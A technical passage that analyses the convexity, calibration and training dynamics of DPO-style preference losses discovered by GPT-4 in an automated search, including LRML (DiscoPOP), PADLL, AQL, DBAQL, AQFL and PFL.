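Reid and Williamson proved a more general result in *Composite Binary Losses* (2009), for losses that combine a proper loss on probabilities with a link, the function that converts a probability into a margin. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) restates their theorem. If η is the predicted probability, the proportional rate of change in η of the proper loss's weight, minus that of the link's slope, must lie between −1/η and 1/(1 − η). With DPO's link, the upper bound becomes the condition above. The lower bound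 is the corresponding condition for pairs with the opposite label.

A positive weight that never rises always satisfies the condition, so multiplying a loss by something that varies with the margin doesn't necessarily break convexity. During the search, GPT-4 tried squaring the DPO loss. The gradient weight of the square is twice the DPO loss, which falls as x grows, so the square is convex. Switching between losses can also preserve convexity. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that if two functions are convex, the larger of the two at each point is also a convex function.

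It is easy to misread such code, because the multiplier in front of a loss is not in general its gradient weight. If the code multiplies the DPO loss L(x) by m(x), and PyTorch differentiates both factors, then

w(x) = m(x) − m′(x) · L(x)/σ(−x).

The second term is zero where m is flat. If the multiplier rises smoothly with the margin, this term reduces the gradient weight and can make it negative, in which case training lowers the margin.

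### PADLL and the jump that training ignores

PADLL multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 when ρ is zero or positive and by 0.45 when ρ is negative. The halving is labeled a "mismatch penalty" in GPT-4's code, but it reduces the influence of pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

As written, PADLL is not monotone, because the loss doubles when a pair crosses from the wrong side to the right one at x = 0. The DPO loss there is 0.693, so PADLL is about 0.312 just to the left of zero and 0.624 at zero itself. It does not fall back to 0.312 until x ≈ 0.88. A pair that has moved to x = −1 also has a lower loss (0.59) than one still at zero.

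The jump does not affect the gradients used in training. The factor comes from a comparison that returns 1 or 0, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where PyTorch has no derivative to return. The gradients therefore depend only on the slopes of the two pieces, and they would be the same if the right-hand piece were shifted down by 0.312 to meet the left-hand one. The average loss could still rise during training when pairs cross to the correct side.

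With the jump removed, the curve falls everywhere and belongs to the monotone margin class. The DPO loss has a slope of −0.5 at zero, so PADLL's slope is −0.225 on the left and −0.45 on the right. The curve falls more steeply as x increases through zero, which a convex curve cannot do. The gradient weight w steps up from 0.45 to 0.9 there, and the growth condition allows no upward step. Each piece is convex on its own, so convexity fails only at zero. If GPT-4 had instead halved the weight of correctly ranked pairs, the slopes would have been −0.45 and −0.225, and the loss would have been convex once the jump was removed.

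This single corner can affect what the policy learns when raters disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer y⁺, so the pair appears in the data in both orders. (Most datasets have one label per pair, but the same reasoning applies to groups of pairs that the network cannot tell apart.) If the margin x is slightly below zero, the majority's labels push it up with strength 0.6 × 0.225 = 0.135. The minority's labels swap the two responses, so their margin is slightly above zero and gets the full weight. They push x down with strength 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. The downward push is stronger, so x settles at about −0.29, on the minority's side of zero.

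If x is slightly above zero, the weights favour the majority and the margin settles at about 1.10. DPO would bring it to 0.41 from either side. PADLL amplifies whichever ranking the policy already has, and it has a resting point on the wrong side whenever the majority is smaller than two thirds. The lowest expected loss is still on the majority's side, so PADLL with the jump removed remains classification-calibrated, but calibration does not guarantee that training will reach that minimum. A loss in the convex margin class cannot have a resting point on the wrong side.

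The problem is less severe because every pair starts training at ρ = 0. The code does not count this as a mismatch, so the first update uses the full weight for both orders and moves x towards the majority. A pair can get stuck below zero only if updates from other data later push it there.

### AQL and its almost constant quantile

AQL multiplies the DPO loss by a gate q and the hinge by 1 − q. The gate is σ(−β(ρ − m)), where m is what the code calls a moving quantile:

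m = 0.5 + 0.01 × (σ(average ρ in the batch) − 0.5).

Since σ lies between 0 and 1, m can only move between 0.495 and 0.505. The code resets the starting value to 0.5 on every call, so nothing carries over from one batch to the next. It never computes a quantile; it only subtracts m from ρ. With β = 0.05, moving m from one end of its range to the other changes the gate by little more than 0.0001. Strictly speaking, even this small dependence on the batch average takes AQL outside the margin losses, but in practice the gate is σ(0.025 − x), a fixed function of the margin.

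The gate is about one half at x = 0. It favours the DPO loss for badly ranked pairs and the hinge for well-ranked ones. Unlike CELL's proportions, these vary with x, and PyTorch differentiates through them, which adds a third term to the slope. Writing L for the DPO loss and H for the hinge, the slope is

f′(x) = qL′(x) + (1 − q)H′(x) − q(1 − q)(L(x) − H(x)).

At x = 0, the DPO part contributes −0.25 and the hinge part −0.49. The third term contributes +0.08 because the hinge is higher than the DPO loss there, so shifting weight from the DPO loss to the hinge raises the blend slightly. The total slope is about −0.67. The same calculation at other points gives the following slopes.

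| x | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of AQL | −0.80 | −0.64 | −0.67 | −0.84 | −0.14 |

The slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right. AQL's slope rises until x ≈ −0.5, then falls until x = 1, where the hinge goes flat and the slope jumps back towards zero. With a fixed gate, AQL is in the monotone margin class because the loss never increases with x, but it is not in the convex class because its slope falls. The third term is only part of the cause. If the code had treated the gate as a constant when differentiating, the slopes at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.9 would have been −0.76, −0.75 and −0.79. The slope would still have fallen slightly after x = 0 because the gate shifts weight towards the steeper of the two losses.

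The failure is milder than PADLL's. AQL's slope steepens by about a third over one and a half units of x, whereas PADLL's doubles at a single point. AQL has resting points on the wrong side only when the majority is below about 56 per cent. But its non-convex stretch, unlike the Savage loss's, includes the point where every pair starts. At β = 0.05, the stretch runs from ρ ≈ −10 to ρ = 20. AQL's gradient weight reaches about 3.2 just before x = 1 and drops to 0.5 just after, so in practice AQL behaves much like a hinge with a soft tail. LRML has the same kind of gate, with the exponential loss in place of the hinge, but its gate is 20 times as steep at β = 0.05.

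## Is the DiscoPOP loss outside the convex family?

LRML, the loss that Lu and colleagues renamed DiscoPOP, is outside the convex family and breaks both of GPO's conditions. It is not convex, and it slopes upwards at the margin where every pair starts, so the first training step pushes the policy towards the rejected response. LRML still depends only on the margin, and it gets its shape from a gate like AQL's but much steeper.

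### A steep gate between two losses

GPT-4's code first computes ρ from the four log-probabilities. It then computes the DPO loss and the exponential loss, both at βρ, and a gate σ(ρ) that rises from 0 to 1 as the margin grows. The output is the DPO loss times one minus the gate, plus the exponential loss times the gate. As a formula,

f(x) = (1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · exp(−x), with τ = 0.05.

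The search used β = 0.05, so x/τ was simply ρ.

A comment in the code describes the gate as based on "log ratio magnitudes". But the gate is nearly open at ρ = 5 and nearly shut at ρ = −5, and a gate based on magnitude would treat the two values the same. GPT-4's label does not describe what the code computes, and the same is true of "mismatch penalty" in PADLL and "moving quantile" in AQL.

Two of the LRML formulas printed in the paper have sign errors, so implementations should follow the code. One has σ − 1 where it should have 1 − σ, which would make the loss about 0.15 at the start of training instead of 0.85. The other has the wrong sign inside the exponential, so the loss would grow without limit as the policy improved.

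The table lists points on the curve at β = 0.05, from badly ranked pairs to well-ranked ones. The last column is the slope with respect to x.

| ρ | x | Gate | DPO loss | Exponential loss | LRML | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1 | 0.000 | 1.313 | 2.718 | 1.313 | −0.73 |
| −5 | −0.25 | 0.007 | 0.826 | 1.284 | 0.829 | −0.51 |
| −2.37 | −0.119 | 0.085 | 0.754 | 1.126 | 0.786 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.847 | +0.78 |
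| 1.44 | 0.072 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.576 | 0.779 | 0.777 | −0.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.368 | 0.368 | −0.37 |

For badly ranked pairs, LRML is the DPO loss, and for well-ranked pairs it is the exponential loss. In between, the loss falls to a local minimum at ρ ≈ −2.37 and rises to a local maximum at ρ ≈ 1.44. After that it only decreases, but it does not drop below its value at the local minimum until ρ ≈ 4.8.

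As in AQL, the gate shifts weight near x = 0 to the higher of the two curves, which raises the blend. LRML's gate shifts it quickly enough that the blend rises even though both curves are falling. At x = 0 the DPO part contributes −0.25 to the slope, the exponential part −0.50, and the movement of the gate +1.53, for a total of +0.78. If the gate were half as steep, the loss would be almost flat at x = 0.

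The gate also removes the exponential loss's most distinctive feature, its very steep penalty for badly ranked pairs, because LRML uses the exponential only where the margin is positive or close to zero. The exponential term has little effect on well-ranked pairs, although Lu and colleagues say it puts more emphasis on large margins. At x = 2, LRML's gradient is 1.14 times as large as DPO's. The ratio is larger just past the hump, about 1.7 at x = 0.25.

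### Positive slope, "negative gradients"

The slope of the LRML loss at ρ = 0 is positive. It is +0.78 per unit of x, or about +0.039 per unit of ρ, which fits the plot in the published version of Lu and colleagues' paper, where the gradient axis runs from −0.04 to 0.04. Lu and colleagues call it surprising that the function has a non-convex segment and "negative gradients" at ρ = 0. If "negative gradients" refers to the slope, the sign is wrong, and a negative slope would not have been surprising, since DPO, SLiC and IPO all have one at zero. The phrase makes sense if it refers to the update, because gradient descent moves against the slope and LRML's first step therefore lowers the margin.

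LRML's gradient weight starts at −1.57. Its first gradient points in the opposite direction to DPO's and is about one and a half times as large. Gradient descent on a single pair, starting from ρ = 0, would converge to ρ ≈ −2.37, where the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 11 in favour of the rejected one.

The paper's positions for the dip and the hump also need correcting. Lu and colleagues give the heights as 0.786 and 0.878, which agree with the table, but they label the positions −2.37 and 1.44 as values of βρ. These are values of ρ at β = 0.05, so the scaled margins βρ are −0.119 and 0.072. At a scaled margin of −2.37, the gate is shut and the loss is about 2.46, three times the height reported for the dip.

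### Which classes LRML leaves

The DiscoPOP loss is not convex. It equals 0.786 at both ρ = −2.37 and ρ ≈ 4.8 but rises well above that value in between, which a convex curve cannot do. The slope of a convex curve also never falls, but this one's falls throughout the range from ρ ≈ −0.3 to ρ ≈ 4.8, which includes the starting point.

LRML also fails GPO's second condition, independently of the first. Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0, but LRML has f′(0) > 0. Rescaling β or the learning rate cannot change the sign of a slope, so no member of the convex margin class can reproduce LRML's first update. The Savage loss is also outside the convex class, but it departs less from it because it starts out almost exactly like DPO.

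LRML is also outside the monotone margin class, because it rises between the dip and the hump. This rise also excludes it from the framework of Zhou and colleagues and the Bregman family of Kim and colleagues, which contain only decreasing curves. The looser boundary in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* excludes LRML too, because its curve falls, rises and falls again.

LRML is still a function of x alone. Adding the same amount to both of the policy's log-probabilities does not change it, and neither does replacing the other pairs in the batch. LRML therefore uses no information that DPO ignores. It is a new choice of f in the general formula f(βρ), which Tang and colleagues had already written down, but their conditions on f exclude it.

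### Why the researchers rewrote the formula

Which class LRML belongs to depends on the version. In GPT-4's code, β multiplies the margin inside the two losses but not inside the gate. Lu and colleagues later added the τ in the formula by replacing the gate σ(ρ) with σ(βρ/0.05). The two versions are identical at β = 0.05, the only value used in the search.

In a margin loss, β is supposed to stretch or squeeze one fixed curve. With GPT-4's gate, changing β changes the curve itself, because the gate keeps its width in ρ while the two losses become steeper or shallower around it. The slope of the original code at zero, per unit of x, is

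f′(0) = −0.75 + 0.0767/β.

The Python function's slope at x = 0 is +0.78 at β = 0.05, reaches zero at β ≈ 0.10, and is −0.44 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25 the curve falls everywhere, so the function belongs to the monotone margin class, although it is still not convex. Whether the function belongs to that class therefore depends on β. The rewritten formula has the dip at every β, between x = −0.119 and x = 0.072.

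Lu and colleagues wanted β to keep its meaning as the strength of the tie to the reference model, and they warned that a loss whose shape depends on β might fail to converge or make the model collapse. They found the same fault in the code of five of their seven published losses: LRML, AQL, DBAQL, AQFL and PFL. They suggested that future searches should force the language model to multiply ρ by β before any other operation on ρ.

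Sakana AI's claim that a language model wrote all of DiscoPOP is accurate for the code that received the score in the search. Lu and colleagues used a version with τ when they varied β. That version includes a human edit, and at any β other than 0.05 it differs from the loss GPT-4 wrote.

### Calibrated, but not neutral about ties

LRML can still be classification-calibrated, since Bartlett and colleagues' test does not require convexity. LRML passes if, for every majority, the expected loss C(x) reaches a lower value on the majority's side than at zero or anywhere on the minority's side.

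The table gives the best margin and compares the two minima. DPO's best margin is there for comparison.

| Share preferring y⁺ | DPO's best x | LRML's best x | Expected loss there | Lowest expected loss at x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | ±0.48 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.787 | 0.793 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.738 | 0.808 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.590 | 0.804 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 0 | 0.786 |

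LRML passes in every row with a majority, and the fol­lowing argument covers the majorities in between. When p is above one half and x is below about −0.21, f(−x) is smaller than f(x), so the mirror-image margin on the correct side has a lower expected loss. When x is between about −0.21 and zero, f(x) is at least 0.786 and f(−x) is at least about 0.809, so the expected loss is at least 0.786p + 0.809(1 − p). The expected loss at x = 0.48 is 0.618p + 0.962(1 − p), which is lower than this bound for every such p. The best margin therefore always has the majority's sign, so LRML is calibrated although it meets neither of GPO's conditions.

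LRML differs most from the convex losses at an even split. Its expected loss has a local peak of 0.847 at x = 0, with the lowest points on either side. Away from the dip, the gate is practically 0 or 1, so for positive x the expected loss is half the sum of exp(−x) and log(1 + exp(x)). Setting the slope to zero gives exp(−x) = σ(x), so exp(−x) = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The minima are therefore at x = 0.48 and x = −0.48, where the expected loss is 0.790.

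No convex loss behaves like this. When raters split evenly, the expected loss at margin x is the average of f(x) and f(−x), which is never below f(0) if f is convex. A margin of zero therefore always minimizes the expected loss, though other margins can do equally well, as all those between −1 and 1 do for the hinge loss.

The definition of calibration does not constrain the best margin when raters split evenly. Bartlett and colleagues point this out for their own non-convex example, the sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(kx), for which every margin is then equally good. LRML's behaviour is stranger, because its two best margins, x = ±0.48, each favour one response. In Bradley–Terry terms, a margin of 0.48 corresponds to a 62 per cent preference. At β = 0.05 it requires ρ ≈ 9.6, so the policy would shift the odds between two equally popular responses by a factor of about 15,000, in a direction the data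 do not determine. DPO would leave the odds unchanged.

Other discovered losses share this property with LRML. For a smooth loss f, the expected loss under an even split has the same curvature at zero as f, so it peaks there if f is non-convex at zero. AQL is non-convex at zero, and PADLL's corner has the same effect. The Savage loss is convex around zero, and its expected loss under an even split is lowest there.

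Calibration also does not ensure that training with LRML reaches the majority's side. At x = 0 the expected loss slopes upwards whenever p is above one half, so training from there first moves towards the minority's side. There is a resting point on that side whatever the size of the majority, at x ≈ −0.24 when 60 per cent of raters agree and at x ≈ −0.12 when they are unanimous. PADLL also has resting points on the minority's side, but training with it starts in the right direction.

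In an experiment on film reviews, Lu and colleagues found that 92 per cent of the training pairs were past the hump. They do not explain how the pairs got there, but the obstacle is small at β = 0.05. The distance from dip to hump is less than 4 units of ρ, so changing the probability of each token in a 200-token response by about 2 per cent is enough to cross it. Updates from other pairs, or one large step, could easily move a margin that far.

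The dip may still have affected the main experiments. Lu and colleagues plotted training statistics for DPO, SLiC, PADLL and LRML, and LRML had the lowest accuracy of the four on the evaluation pairs, as we would expect from a loss that pulls margins near zero to the wrong side. However, the LRML model's written answers scored no worse than the DPO model's on MT-Bench, with 7.916 against 7.888.

### Does the dip catch noisy pairs?

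Lu and colleagues suggest that the unusual region might help by introducing a curriculum or some randomness into training. They also suggest that the dip could catch pairs with noisy or incorrect labels.

Lu and colleagues tested this idea on the IMDb film reviews. The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. Each pair of responses has a preference label, and a separate classifier scores the sentiment of both responses, so the gap between the scores indicates how clear the preference is. They sorted the training pairs by where their margins lay on the LRML curve and found 1.35 per cent between the dip and the hump. These pairs had an average score gap of 0.98, against 3.90 for the rest. The labels of such close pairs are the hardest to get right, so Lu and colleagues took this as empirical support for their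 hypothesis.

"The rest" combines two groups with very different average gaps. The paper reports an average of 4.09 for pairs below the dip (6.22 per cent of the total) and 1.14 for pairs above the hump (92.43 per cent), but these two averages appear to have been swapped. As printed, the three groups would give an overall average of about 1.32, but the paper reports 3.86. Swapping the two averages gives 3.86.

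After the correction, the average gap is 4.09 for the well-ranked pairs, 1.14 for the pairs below the dip, and 0.98 for the pairs inside it. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap. Close pairs are therefore common wherever the policy doesn't rank the chosen response clearly higher. There are more than four times as many pairs below the dip as inside it.

This pattern could occur without a dip in the loss. If two reviews are almost equally positive, the policy can learn little from their label, so the margin is likely to stay small or take the wrong sign under any loss. Sorting the same pairs by their margins after DPO training would show whether LRML contributes to the pattern.

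The count is also uncertain. If Lu and colleagues sorted the pairs by scaled margin, as their labels indicate, the interval from −2.37 to 1.44 is 20 times as wide as the dip-to-hump region, and at most 1.35 per cent of the pairs fall inside that region.

The mechanism is also not well suited to wrong labels. Unlike the Savage loss, LRML does not flatten out for badly ranked pairs, so a mislabelled pair at x = −1 produces as large a gradient as it would under DPO. Only pairs already close to zero can get stuck, and LRML pulls those towards a slightly negative margin rather than ignoring them.

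### What goes wrong at other values of β

The film-review experiment also tested LRML at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 5, using the rewritten formula. Training converged for values from 0.025 to 1 but failed at 0.01, 2.5 and 5. Lu and colleagues think it probably failed because the search used only β = 0.05.

At β = 0.01 the model learned to write mostly negative reviews, the opposite of its task, and its average reward was about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the local minimum, and the shape of the curve supports this. The dip's position is fixed in x, so its width in ρ grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.01 the bottom is at ρ ≈ −12 and the hump is at ρ ≈ 7. To escape, a pair's ρ must rise five times as far as at β = 0.05. For a pair at the bottom, the odds have shifted towards the rejected review by a factor of more than 100,000. A policy trained to such margins would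 probably write negative reviews.

The failures at 2.5 and 5 looked different. The loss spiked, then read zero, and the model's outputs became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Lu and colleagues suggest that the non-convex part may have produced a large gradient, and that clipping the gradients could help. But the slope of the non-convex part never exceeds about 0.82 per unit of x, while the DPO loss approaches a slope of 1 for badly ranked pairs at the same β.

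Numerical overflow is another possible explanation. The code computes exp(−x) for every pair and then multiplies it by the gate. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−x) overflows to infinity once x is below about −89. By then the gate has rounded to exactly zero, and zero times infinity is NaN. At β = 0.05 this would require ρ below about −1,770, which is very unlikely, but at β = 5 a ρ of −18 is enough. If a few pairs drifted that far, the loss would spike and then become NaN. Nobody has confirmed this cause. If it is right, clipping would not help, because a clipped NaN is still NaN, but it would help to rewrite the code so that it never evaluates the exponential where the gate is zero.

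### A useful feature or an accident?

The dip appears to be an accident. It exists because GPT-4 left β out of the gate and the researchers had fixed β at 0.05. If the prompt had specified 0.25, the same code would have produced a curve with no dip. In its comment, GPT-4 mentioned only mixing two losses, and the scores it received contained no information about the curve's shape.

A search guided by scores can keep a helpful feature that nobody intended, but the search scores give little evidence that LRML's dip helped. CELL, which mixes the same two losses in constant proportions and has no dip, scored 7.925, slightly above LRML. LRML did better than CELL on later tests, but the dip may have had nothing to do with that. The two losses also differ for badly ranked pairs, where CELL keeps half of the exponential loss and LRML keeps none.

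A one-line code change could test which explanation is right. If PyTorch treated the gate as a constant when differentiating, LRML would still blend the same two losses in the same proportions at every margin, but the +1.53 that the changing gate adds to the slope would disappear. The effective slope at zero would then be −0.75, and training would push the margin in the right direction everywhere. If a model trained this way did worse than one trained with LRML, the dip, which is the most unusual part of the DiscoPOP curve, would be useful. If it did as well, the dip would be a harmless by-product of the code.

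## Do extra inputs, such as batch statistics, take a loss outside the family?

Four of the seven published losses use something besides a pair's own margin. AQL uses the average margin of the batch, though this hardly affects the loss. DBAQL (Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss) and AQFL (Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss) depend on how widely the margins in a batch are spread. PFL (Policy Focused Loss) depends on which response has the higher probability under the policy alone. Strictly, these inputs mean that none of the four is a margin loss. But for any one pair, all four still have equal and opposite gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities, as DPO does. GPT-4 also wrote candidates without that symmetry, but none of them are on the published list.

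### How one pair's loss comes to depend on another

GPT-4's functions process a batch of pairs at a time. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the training library that Lu and colleagues adapted, the loss function takes the log-probabilities for a batch and returns one loss for each example. The function can average over the batch while computing these losses, as the KTO code in GPT-4's prompt did. The unit test rejected functions that returned a single number for the whole batch, but not functions whose separate losses depended on one another.

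Each of the eight chips processed two pairs at a time, so no call to the loss function received more than two. The weights changed only after each chip had processed eight such batches, or 128 pairs across all the chips. GPT-4's prompt included the value of β but not the batch size, and the unit test's error messages refer to ten inputs.

### DBAQL and the variance of two numbers

DBAQL blends a logistic and an exponential loss:

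σ(V) · log(1 + exp(−x/0.9)) + (1 − σ(V)) · exp(−0.9x),

where V is the variance of ρ over the batch. The code also computes a "moving quantile", with the same formula and constants as AQL's, and then never uses it. Deleting that line would change nothing.

By default, as PyTorch's *torch.var* documents, the variance function applies Bessel's correction, which means dividing by one less than the number of values. For two pairs, this gives

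V = (ρ₁ − ρ₂)²/2.

So V measures how far apart two margins are, but not whether the policy ranks either pair correctly. The variance is zero for two pairs at ρ = 20 and also for two pairs at ρ = −20. With one pair per chip, the calculation would divide by zero and PyTorch would return NaN, as a user found in the forum thread *Std of single element tensor is nan*.

The variance V is never negative, so the logistic loss always has at least half the weight. At V = 5 its weight is 0.993, and DBAQL is almost exactly DPO with β replaced by β/0.9, an increase of 11 per cent. In a batch of two pairs, V reaches 5 when the margins differ by only 3.2, which is a small gap given that x reaches 1 at ρ = 20. If margins followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, V would exceed 5 in about 82 per cent of two-pair batches and in nearly all larger ones.

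However, a pair's loss does depend on the other pair in its batch. A pair at ρ = 0 has a loss of 0.847 if the other pair is also at 0, but 0.693 if the other pair is at 10. This also makes DBAQL sensitive to the number of pairs processed at a time, which engineers usually choose to fit the memory of their chips. Processing four pairs at a time instead of two, and accumulating half as many batches, changes DBAQL's update but leaves DPO's the same apart from rounding.

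### A force that pushes margins apart

PyTorch differentiates through V, since the code does not tell it to treat the variance as a constant. Each margin therefore receives a push that depends on the other one. Write D for the average logistic loss of the two pairs and E for their average exponential loss. Besides the usual slope, the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to ρ₁ contains the term

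σ(V)(1 − σ(V)) · (ρ₁ − ρ₂) · (D − E).

The term for ρ₂ is the same with the opposite sign. The logistic curve here lies below the exponential one at every margin, so D − E is always negative, and the two terms push the higher margin up and the lower one down. Spreading the margins out increases V, which shifts weight to the logistic loss, the smaller of the two, so the policy can reduce DBAQL without improving any ranking.

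This force is strong at β = 0.05. Suppose the two margins are 0.5 and −0.5, so the policy ranks the second pair wrongly. If the variance were treated as a constant, DBAQL would push both margins up about 1.4 times as hard as DPO does. With the extra term, it pushes the higher margin up 7.2 times as hard as DPO does, but it makes the wrong ranking worse by pushing the lower margin *down* 4.3 times as hard as DPO would push it up.

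For margins near zero, this reversal happens whenever they differ by between about 0.24 and 2.9. Under the same normal distribution as before, that would be roughly 15 per cent of batches. It cannot happen on the first step, when every margin is zero and the term vanishes. It never happens in a margin loss, because the push on a pair depends only on that pair's x.

For any fixed V, DBAQL is a mixture of two convex, decreasing curves in constant proportions, so it belongs to both the convex and the monotone margin class. If GPT-4's code had treated V as a constant, training would have used a slightly different member of the convex class for each batch.

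### AQFL and its distance from a moving point

AQFL blends the DPO loss with the hinge. The blend depends on how far ρ is from a point c, which the code calls an "adaptive quantile":

c = 0.95 · s · (average of σ(−ρ)) + 0.05 · σ(average of ρ),

where s is the standard deviation of ρ in the batch. This is not a quantile either. A quantile is a value with a given share of the data below it, whereas c is positive even if every margin in the batch is negative. Lu and colleagues print a slightly different formula for c, with a bracket in another place, which makes c about 5 per cent larger when it is large.

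Some hand-designed losses use quantiles. One is AOT, which compares sorted quantiles and so has little to sort when there are only two pairs. The current version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists AOT and notes that larger batches on each chip help.

The weight on the DPO loss is

r = σ(0.1 · |ρ − c|),

and the hinge gets 1 − r. A distance cannot be negative, so r lies between one half and 1. It is 0.73 at a distance of 10, 0.88 at 20 and 0.99 at 46. Far from c in either direction, AQFL is therefore close to DPO, and the hinge never has the larger share.

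When the policy ranks both pairs in the batch well, σ(−ρ) is close to zero for each, and c is about 0.05 whatever the spread. AQFL is then practically a fixed curve in x that falls everywhere but isn't convex. The weight r has a sharp minimum at c, where the hinge is higher than the DPO loss, so the blend has a corner that points upwards. The slope changes there from about −0.60 on the left to −0.90 on the right, which is the same kind of failure as PADLL's. If c exceeds about 17, the curve also rises slightly over a short stretch, so it leaves the monotone class too.

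Gradients also flow between pairs here, but more weakly, because r changes by at most 0.025 per unit of distance. AQFL pushes both margins up, 1.8 times as hard as DPO for the one at 0.5 and 1.1 times as hard for the one at −0.5.

### PFL and what the policy prefers by itself

PFL computes each pair's loss without using the rest of the batch. The loss is half the logistic loss when the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and twice the hinge loss otherwise. This test does not use the frozen copy. GPT-4 left β out of the code, so both losses take ρ itself, as if β were 1. Lu and colleagues put β back for the film-review experiment.

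The margin ρ is the policy's gap between the two log-probabilities minus the reference model's gap, so it does not determine the sign of the policy's gap. In the table, the reference model ranks pair A correctly and pair B wrongly. The policy then raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 in each pair.

| Pair | Reference (chosen, rejected) | Policy (chosen, rejected) | ρ | PFL | Slope per unit of ρ |
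|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the start | −100, −110 | −100, −110 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| B, at the start | −110, −100 | −110, −100 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A, later | −100, −110 | −98, −110 | 2 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| B, later | −110, −100 | −108, −100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs start at ρ = 0, so every margin loss would weight them equally. In the first update, PFL weights B eight times as heavily as the other pair. No choice of f can produce this difference, so PFL is outside GPO's general formula, not just its conditions on f.

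The last row shows a flaw in PFL. According to the code comments, PFL should emphasise incorrect predictions, and at first it does. But the hinge goes flat at ρ = 1, so PFL stops training pair B long before the policy prefers the chosen response, which requires ρ to exceed 10. With β = 0.05 in place, the hinge would have gone flat at ρ = 20.

PFL also passes one of the tests for margin losses. Adding the same amount to the policy's log-probabilities for both responses changes neither ρ nor the policy's ranking, so the loss stays the same. To see that PFL depends on the ranking as well as ρ, one has to shift the chosen response's log-probability by the same amount under the policy and the reference model, which leaves ρ unchanged but can reverse the policy's ranking.

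PFL's update for a single pair still points along the gradient of ρ, and the extra input changes only the size of the step. This is because, as in PADLL, both branches depend on the policy only through ρ, and training ignores the jump between them.

The second candidate in the run log, a relative of PFL, subtracts from ρ an "adaptive margin" equal to the absolute size of the policy's gap minus that of the reference model's. The policy's gap cancels out of the formula when the policy ranks the pair correctly, which makes the gradient zero, and counts twice when it ranks the pair wrongly. The loss therefore trains only on pairs that the policy currently gets wrong. GPT-4's explanation for the loss's poor score, possible "variability or penalization", does not seem to take this into account.

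### When the direction changes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a simple way to tell whether a loss changes the direction of the update. For any loss computed from one pair's log-probabilities, the gradient step is

d⁺ · ∇log π(y⁺) − d⁻ · ∇log π(y⁻).

d⁺ measures how hard the loss pushes the chosen response up, and d⁻ measures how hard it pushes the rejected one down. In a margin loss, both equal −βf′(x). They are also equal in PFL and in the three losses that use batch statistics, since those depend on the policy only through the margins. If d⁺ and d⁻ differ, the step has a direction that no margin loss can produce from that pair, whatever the shape of f.

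This matters because the two gradients usually overlap. The responses answer the same prompt, so a change that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely as well. Chen and colleagues work out what happens for very small steps. The chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate

d⁺ · ‖∇log π(y⁺)‖² − d⁻ · ⟨∇log π(y⁺), ∇log π(y⁻)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures the overlap. Say the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and an inner product of 1.2. With d⁺ = d⁻ = 1, the chosen response's log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one's at 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. The margin grows, but both responses become less likely. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number makes this faster or slower and never changes the signs.

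*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) suggests setting d⁺/d⁻ to the length of the rejected response's gradient divided by the length of the chosen response's gradient. In this example the ratio is 1.5 and the rates become +0.3 and −0.45, so the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it.

GPT-4 tried a loss with unequal weights late in the logged run. It called it the reinforced-margin loss. Write a for the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training and b for the change in the rejected one's, so that ρ = a − b. The loss is

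log(1 + exp(−β(a + 0.1))) + log(1 + exp(β(b − 0.1))).

Here d⁺ depends only on a, and d⁻ only on b. They are equal at the start, so the first step has the same direction as DPO's, but after that they can differ. For example, DPO would treat two pairs with ρ = 40 identically, but this loss can weight them differently. If a = 20 and b = −20, the two weights are equal. If a = −20 and b = −60, both responses have lost probability, and the loss pushes the chosen one up about 15 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

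Apart from β and the offset of 0.1, these are the weights that Chen and colleagues list for DIL-BCE, a hand-designed objective. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and with DIL-BCE, both widened the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while DIL-BCE largely avoided lowering that of the chosen one. GPT-4's first code for its own version failed the unit test. The corrected code scored below DPO, and GPT-4 then stopped developing it.

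It had arrived there from a "triplet" loss, a design from embedding learning that compares an anchor with a positive and a negative example. The revised triplet code subtracts two distances that both contain the policy's log-probability for the chosen response, so the policy cancels out and the function could not have trained anything. It failed the unit test, but only because its output had the wrong shape.

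The certainty-scaled loss, which came next, multiplies a logistic loss on the policy's own gap by the average of |a| and |b|. GPT-4 proposed it to tie the loss to the policy's certainty. But a and b are both zero at the start of training, so every pair's loss starts at zero, which is the minimum because the loss can't be negative. The first gradient is also zero, because PyTorch takes the slope of an absolute value at zero to be zero, and if rounding error moves the policy slightly, the gradient moves it back. The loss does fall outside the margin form in the strong sense, since d⁺ and d⁻ generally differ. But its low score is probably close to what the model would have scored with no preference training, so it isn't evidence about whether unequal weights help.

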